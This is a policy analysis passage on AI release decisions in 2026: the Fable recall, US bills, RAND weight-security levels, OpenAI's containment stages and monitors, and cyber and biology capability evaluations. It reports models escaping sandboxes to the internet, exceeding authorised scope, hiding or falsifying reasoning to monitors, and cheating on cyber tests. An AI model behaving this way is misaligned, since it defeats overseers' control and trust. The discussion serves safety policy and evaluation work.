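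That argument supports watching Fable closely, but it doesn't explain why the government acted when it did. Officials knew before the release that no safeguards were perfect, since Anthropic had said so and had let the government test them. The new evidence was the Amazon report, which added little, judging by the published account. Anthropic reports that researchers from the government's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts gave it little support for a recall, though the centre has not published its findings.

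The order was also a poor match for the danger. Export law controls who receives an item, so the order excluded a British hospital and some of the engineers who had built the model. An American criminal could still have used Fable if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. Everyone got the model back after Anthropic improved a safeguard, a remedy that had nothing to do with nationality.

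The motive for the order was also in doubt, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk only three months earlier. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme concern about national security. He found the order inconsistent with the administration's willingness to sell advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Such marketing might have alarmed officials, but it is poor evidence about a particular bypass.

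The public evidence justified demanding a quick repair, but not a recall. Secret evidence could change that conclusion. The case for a recall would be easier to judge if the government had said beforehand what kind of bypass would lead to one. Anthropic complained that if any narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these. But "existing tools" includes other AI models, so the score for the same bypass would fall as those models improved. A government that adopted the standard would therefore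 face the same problem as in marginal-risk analysis, where the baseline for measuring risk keeps changing.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret threshold

While Fable was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the public launch until July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited preview "government-mandated", while Sobhan describes it as a request. The difference may have mattered little to OpenAI, because the government had just forced a rival's model off the market.

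The administration had promised a more regular process on June 2, a week before Fable's release. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days.

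The order also says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to achieve much the same effect as such a requirement.

By the August deadline, an official had told reporters that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not published it. After officials met technology companies in August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models.

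Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on questions it had seen. But the level of ability at which a model is covered, and the rules for what happens next, could still be public. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats two companies alike. The exemption is also questionable. Low cost may be a fair sign that a model is weak today, but no later order can correct an error about an open model.

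In late September the administration turned to a lighter approach. Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord under which the companies will adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the president called this "self-policing". A new Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027.

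### Who can stop a release now

| Place | Authority | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | Can restrict access by foreign nationals under export law, which in June stopped all use |
| European Union | European Commission | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| United Kingdom | None with this specific task | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot forbid a release |
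| China | Cyberspace Administration | Can refuse to register a public service, or order its suspension |

The European Commission's power is the closest to a line drawn by law for dangerous general-purpose models. The Commission can demand safeguards after an evaluation raises serious concern, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the developer makes the first judgement before release. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, promise not to put a model on the European market unless they have found its systemic risk acceptable. CMS also points out that the AI Act may not apply if a developer blocks a model in Europe and someone elsewhere uses it to attack European systems.

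Some European politicians responded to the recall of Fable by calling Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch", and they wanted Europe to have its own AI systems. A country that depends on another's models can lose access to them for reasons it had no say in judging.

In Britain, other regulators can act within their own fields, for example if a service breaks data-protection law, but none is responsible for deciding whether a model's help with hacking or weapons makes it too dangerous to release.

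China has the most direct control before a launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns the service's output, especially on politics, so a model could pass and still be very good at finding software flaws. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they are a poor fit for model weights that anyone in the world can download.

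### The bills before Congress

Several American bills would replace the improvised use of export law with a power meant for the purpose. They differ on when the government may step in.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would act earliest. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model has dangerous cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could fail to finish its review before a dangerous model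 is released.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This is a much higher bar than the government met with Fable, at least on the public evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws.

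Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a system had caused certain catastrophes. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model once they have released its weights, so the Act would either leave out open models or effectively forbid them.

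Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on developers, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". None of the bills can guarantee such a process. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could still call a risk imminent, but would have to make a specific claim, and a court could test that claim if the law allowed an appeal.

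Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must still get past a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

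## The case for making security readiness the condition of release

A government with clear power to block a model's release would still need to know when to do so. One answer is that no capability is too dangerous in itself, and that the decision should depend on security. A model that can find thousands of software flaws does much less damage once owners have repaired their systems and the developer can keep out thieves and impostors. Before a release, then, the developer should ask whether it can guard and contain the model, and whether the people exposed to its misuse can withstand it.

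OpenAI already decides partly in this way. It released Astra with the Critical rating unchanged once it had come to trust the safeguards.

### Guarding the weights

A company that withholds a model still has the weights on its computers, and a thief who copies them gets everything the company withheld. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), explains that theft is attractive because models cost far more to train than to run. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. A thief pays only the running costs and, like anyone using open weights, escapes the developer's safeguards.

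RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since a perfect firewall won't stop a bribed engineer. RAND therefore defined five overall security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop.

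| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Use multifactor login, update software, log access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights only on servers, track every copy, have outsiders review the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
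| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolate the stored weights and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep stored weights on a completely isolated network and supervise everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is one in 100, and through four, one in 10,000. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, which they would not be if one administrator had the keys to all four and could let a thief through.

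The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out ten gigabytes a day, copying the model takes 200 days, so the guards have a long time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would badly hinder staff and still not stop theft.

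RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Selling a model makes it harder to guard because customers need a connection to it. Even RAND's SL5 rules exempt weights in production use from full isolation. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

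In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said that no company had publicly stated its security level by May 2025. Her informed guess was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its new security standard was aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to SL3.

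By 2026 some of the measures had become more specific. OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights in August, when it first suspected that Astra might be Critical. In its safety overview for the finished model, OpenAI added that it encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. But outsiders still cannot tell from a list of controls which attackers those controls would stop. There is also no settled account of the top security level, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is only a first revision.

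If Thiergart was right, most laboratories in 2025 were building defences against criminals. A model that can break into well-defended systems would also interest intelligence agencies. Withholding such a model might keep it from criminals but not from a determined state. Withholding it is still worthwhile, because public release would give it to both. But a developer that cannot guard a model against the people who most want it could lose it to theft long before release, so the safest time to strengthen security is before training the model.

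Guarding the weights may also fail to keep the ability secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how behind a model, which a rival could use to build its own. A developer can lock weights in one place, but the know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

### Containing the model

A developer also has to stop the model itself from acting outside the laboratory. During 2026, models under test at several companies reached other people's systems. A news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) mentions security incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had configured the test wrongly. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according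 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but the companies' own disclosures establish that a model can do harm before release.

In its November policy, OpenAI requires a safety review each time a model moves to the next of three stages:

- **Research.** The model trains with no live internet access. It runs in a sandbox with few privileges, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, on a cluster that OpenAI has cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, so that staff can find the gaps.
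- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the policy.
- **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company can use the model.

OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet know whether the model will behave as intended. An isolated model can't do much useful work, so OpenAI gives it more access at each later stage and relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A mistake about how the model behaves therefore does more harm at each stage.

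Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. In August OpenAI described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. IT之家 reports that a newer "Control Room" can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the last step, and a model could still act for most of an hour while people work out what it is doing, so OpenAI also needs the isolation to hold.

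On September 20, a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

A review before internal use can also miss behaviour that takes longer to appear. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let more of its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but should no longer be the main method of control. It would give more weight to deploying in stages, monitoring the model at work and requiring developers to renew their permission to use it. A developer could then pass a review in April but fail one in June because its staff had given the model harder tasks.

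### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example so far of a model held back because its developer was not ready. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave a less specific explanation, that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

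A dangerous level of ability alone cannot explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it released GPT-6.1 Terra that October with the same Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI seems to have lacked confidence that Astra would do only what people had asked. Trusted access would not have solved this. A vetted security firm that tells an agent to test one server needs it to leave the neighbouring servers alone, and checking the firm's identity does not ensure that it will.

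### Doubts among the staff

Other unreleased models may have similar problems. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. They also said that the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

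Readers cannot check who these sources are, how many colleagues agree with them or whether they worked on the models in question. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Still, the account fits what people at the companies have said openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI shelved a model over its behaviour the same month.

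One proposal in the staff debates is to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first point, because unreleased models carried it out. Keeping the strongest models internal would also limit their use to a few companies and make the weights a better target for theft. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

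### When knowledge helps defenders more than attackers

Even a developer that can guard and contain a model has to consider what will happen once other people can use it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined an earlier form of this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), on when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. Computer-security researchers often publish software flaws because doing so speeds up repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that publishing their own work would have the same effect.

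Whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more may depend on several facts about each case. Attackers may already have the knowledge, or be about to discover it, in which case secrecy gives little protection. One side may be better able to use the knowledge. Publication may bring in more people to look for a defence, but that helps only if an effective defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it.

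Whether publishing a security flaw does less harm than keeping it secret can depend on how quickly computers are repaired. Suppose 10,000 computers share a flaw that only one criminal group knows about, and the group breaks into ten of them a week. If the flaw stays secret, the group makes 520 break-ins in a year. If researchers publish the flaw together with a repair, more attackers join in, and together they break into 1% of the unrepaired computers each week, starting with 100. If owners repair half of the remaining computers every week, the total is about 200 break-ins. If they repair 5% a week, it is about 1,860 in the first year, far more than if the flaw had stayed secret.

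Software is a favourable case because fixes are easy to distribute, although customers still have to install them. RAND describes how a breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

Biology is much less favourable. A new vaccine takes months or years to develop, and then factories have to produce it and clinics give it to people one at a time. An attacker who learns of a weakness in human immunity might therefore have a long time to use it. Defences such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against many pathogens. They are worth having whatever AI can do, but they reduce the danger without removing the weakness.

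Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about published research, which attackers and defenders can read on the same day. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This head start shifts the balance toward defenders only if they can use the time, and in biology they can do much less with it.

### A period for adaptation

A head start is also temporary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should not expect to keep a dangerous ability out of other people's hands permanently. The first developer to reach an ability needs a great deal of money and computing power, but later developers can match it with less, until many people have it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare.

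Suppose the first model with a given ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it halves every six months. A group with $1 million could train its own after a little more than three years. That is long enough to repair a lot of software. It might be long enough to set up checks on DNA orders in many countries, but probably not to refit the ventilation in every school and hospital.

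Toner's proposal is more realistic than permanent secrecy, and it gives officials a task rather than a ban to defend. It depends on two conditions, neither of which a government can assume. First, the weights must stay secure, because a theft or an open release would immediately end the buffer for anyone who got a copy. In the example, a developer with SL2 security might expect the buffer to last three years when it would last only three weeks. Second, defenders must know that the ability exists. If a company discovers it in March and tells nobody until a rival publishes a similar model the next year, most of the people who needed to prepare will have lost that time.

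### Telling defenders first

Software researchers customarily tell maintainers about a flaw before they tell the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar procedure for dangerous abilities in AI models. Whoever finds such an ability, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public finds out.

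O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In the cyber case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and works with the government to use that ability to defend critical infrastructure. In the biological case, improvements to an open-source design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. People already have the tool, so governments follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, reporting the capability leads to repairs in the cyber case but to a long programme of work in the biological case.

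The procedure needs agreement on what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. One company might then report everything for fear of liability and overwhelm the coordinator, while another might report nothing because it could not tell whether the law would protect it if it did. O'Brien and colleagues also found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as deception by the model itself, so reports about those risks might not get past the coordinator.

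In 2024, proposals to make security readiness a condition of release could build on the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The June 2026 order partly replaces those duties with voluntary early access, but only for models with strong cyber abilities. Meanwhile, private companies have made their own arrangements. In Glasswing, Anthropic both found the vulnerabilities and coordinated their disclosure, and it chose which defenders to tell.

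Even a good coordinator could not fully copy the way people report software flaws. A report of a single flaw usually has one obvious recipient, the maintainer, and has served its purpose once the fix is released. But a report that a model can find flaws in nearly any program concerns every maintainer. The more maintainers the coordinator tells, the less likely the ability is to stay secret, so at some point the coordinator has to accept that attackers will hear about it too.

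### How much readiness is enough

Critics can object that nobody is ever fully ready. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, some owners never install fixes, and there is no vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has made yet. A cautious official could cite any of these facts to delay a model's release forever, while a company in a hurry could use them to argue that its present safeguards will have to do because perfect readiness is impossible.

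This is a serious problem if the only rule is to release when ready. It is less serious if the developer compares the harm another month of preparation would prevent with the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose releasing a model today would do 10 units of expected harm, each month of preparation halves the remaining harm, and each month of delay loses 2 units of benefit. The first month prevents 5 units of harm and the second prevents 2.5, so both are worthwhile. The third would prevent only 1.25, less than the benefit lost. The best delay is therefore two months, even though 2.5 units of expected harm remain. The developer should then release the model if its remaining benefit exceeds that harm, and otherwise keep it restricted.

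When preparation is slow, a short delay may not be worthwhile. If a month of work on biological defences removed only 1% of the harm, it would prevent 0.1 units, less than the 2 units lost by delaying. The developer would then have to choose between releasing the model despite the risk and restricting it for as long as the risk lasted. If there is no workable defence against a model's ability, waiting until we are ready means much the same as never releasing the model, so the readiness view gives nearly the same answer as a fixed capability threshold.

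Nobody has reliable figures for such a calculation, but a developer can still define readiness in advance. For a model that could attack well-defended networks, it might require protection at RAND's SL4 confirmed by outside testers, a shutdown that works within minutes, and a set period of early access for the maintainers of named systems. It could also set a date after which anyone who wants more delay has to explain what the extra time would achieve. RAND's levels describe how much protection a developer has, but someone still has to decide how much a particular model needs.

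OpenAI has published its stages and some of its response times, but it decides for itself whether a model may move to the next stage. Its new outside assessors could make those decisions easier to check. ITPro reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

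A developer could still relax a published condition when a competitor releases first, as OpenAI's framework allows in some circumstances. The competitor's release may remove much of the reason to wait, even though hospitals and software maintainers are no readier, because the attackers they were preparing for can now use the competitor's model.

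## Whether tests can show that a model is over the line

A developer cannot judge whether hospitals are ready for a model without knowing what the model could do to them. Capability thresholds and limits on expected harm depend on the same knowledge, and even people who favour open release want somebody to measure the added risk. Only a policy of releasing every model regardless of risk would not need tests. But nobody can settle the question directly by giving the model to criminals and measuring the harm, so testers have to run safer, easier tests and infer the danger from the results.

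### What failure and success each show

Suppose a model tries to take over a practice network that is full of known flaws and has nobody guarding it. If the model fails, it would probably also fail against a bank, which is harder to attack, so the failure is evidence of safety. If it succeeds, that shows only that the practice network would not stop an attacker, and the bank may still be safe.

A model that cannot answer questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. But a model can answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its biology questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38%. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models scored far higher, but cautioned that knowledge alone does not match the help a trained researcher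 gives in the laboratory.

Whenever a model succeeds at a test, its developer can say that the test was too easy and commission a harder one. The test often was too easy, but a developer that always reasons this way will keep releasing models until one succeeds at a test that nobody can dismiss, and such a test may not exist when it is needed.

A model's failure on a test can also mislead. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack machinery. By the next month a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A failure supports a claim of safety only if the test was easier than a real attack in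 every way that mattered, and if the testers gave the model as many attempts and as much computing power as an attacker would.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known test is a practice network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone, usually with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

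The table gives the main results. The earlier ones come mostly from a compilation by Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
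| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Both counts for GPT-5.5 come from AISI. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first, two completions in ten attempts, when Mythos Preview had three. Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5 three completions. AISI said Mythos Preview's count had risen to six because it had tested a newer version, but did not explain why GPT-5.5's count changed. Three is the more recent figure, though Anterola and colleagues were still using two in July. They also list 22 steps beside six completions for Mythos Preview, which seems to combine results from the two versions.

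One extra completion is weak evidence of greater ability. If a model completes the attack in two of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. For three of ten, the range is about 7% to 65%. Even the jump from three completions to six could have been partly luck, although the newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

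In July, AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights within days. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. But it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, which averaged 11. By then four closed models had completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

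The Last Ones is easier than a real network in several ways. Its designers deliberately built in a route to full control, nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. Even that is serious, because there are many such companies. But the six completions do not justify assuming a 60% chance of success against large firms, as the estimate of expected harm discussed earlier did.

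Testers agree that tests of hacking ability need active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* makes this argument, and AISI is building test networks with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, partly because undefended networks no longer distinguish well between the strongest models.

Averages also don't show why a model stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the progress curves whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. The cause matters for an open model because someone else could build software to track the plan for it.

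### How the computing budget changes the result

A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, runs commands, reads the output and tries again. If testers stop it after a fixed number of tokens, they may record a failure only because it ran out of tokens. Older models usually got stuck early, so a larger token budget made little difference. Since late 2025, AISI has found that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

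On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so some of the zeros in the table are weaker evidence that a model can't complete the task. Opus 4.5 completed none of its 15 attempts, but AISI ran only five of them to 100 million tokens. The other ten stopped at 10 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where more tokens stop helping. It counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI had said in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, but McFadyen and colleagues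 used the newer version.

No standard correction can predict a model's high-budget score from its low-budget score, because the gain from a larger budget depends on the test. In the same study, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. A far larger increase added almost nothing on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder problems, so testing with a small fixed budget can miss part of the progress between generations.

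Tests with low token limits are still useful for measuring trends, but a developer should not use them to claim that a model is incapable of something. AISI tracks progress on shorter hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which makes models from different years comparable. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle.

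An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 at advertised prices for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model costing $85 a run succeeded one time in ten, an attacker would spend $850 on average for each success. Real attackers may not get ten tries at the same company, since a failed attempt could alert its staff, but they can move on to another.

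### A rule that a single success can trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers share a minimum rule based on The Last Ones. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions was "distinguishable from zero". Testers would have to fix in advance the number of attempts, a budget of 100 million tokens, and the software through which the model works. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues see the first completions as a real change in what AI can do.

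They did not want the decision to depend on one lucky run. Instead of using the observed rate, they therefore take a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the smallest true success rate that is still plausible given the results. The rule is triggered when this bound is above zero. They specify the Clopper–Pearson method, which at the usual 95% level works as follows for one success in ten attempts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. The lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%:

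*p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%

Since 0.25% is more than zero, a single success triggers the rule, which the confidence bound was supposed to prevent. Running more attempts does not help, because one success in 1,000 still gives a lower bound above zero, about 0.0025%. A model whose true rate was exactly zero could never succeed, so any success rules out that rate, and the rule amounts to "at least one completion".

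In a real case, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it would need stronger safeguards under the rule. It would not need them if that run had failed.

The obvious fix is to require a lower bound above some positive figure, such as 5%. With ten attempts, two successes give a lower bound of about 2.5% and three give about 6.7%, so a model would need three successes to meet the rule. GPT-5.5 would not have met it on AISI's first count but would have on the later one. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a figure because somebody would have to defend choosing 5% over 4% or 10%. The objection is fair, but the rule cannot do what they wanted without a figure.

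A stricter requirement also lets a larger number of dangerous models through. A model with a true success rate of 30% would get fewer than three successes in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. The existing rule can also miss models with lower success rates. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would record no successes in about 60% of ten-attempt tests, but in only about 8% of 50-attempt tests. Running more attempts would therefore improve the rule more than changing the bound.

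It would be reasonable to keep the single-success rule if its supporters defended it openly as one.

 

One genuine completion proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, and attackers can try repeatedly. A model judged to be over the line would need better safeguards but would not be banned. Testers would have to check that the completion was genuine, because a model may sometimes reach the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

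Anterola and colleagues intend this rule as the lowest of several. A higher one would apply to models that find flaws in real software by themselves. They think AI has already reached that level for open-source programs, citing TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days. The highest would apply to models that can break into well-defended systems without help, an ability that The Last Ones cannot measure.

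### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can attack a practice network by itself, but most biological work still needs a person in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) therefore tested how well people worked with the models. The study randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus.

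The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%). The trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole process.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, the trial would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The individual tasks gave more information because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

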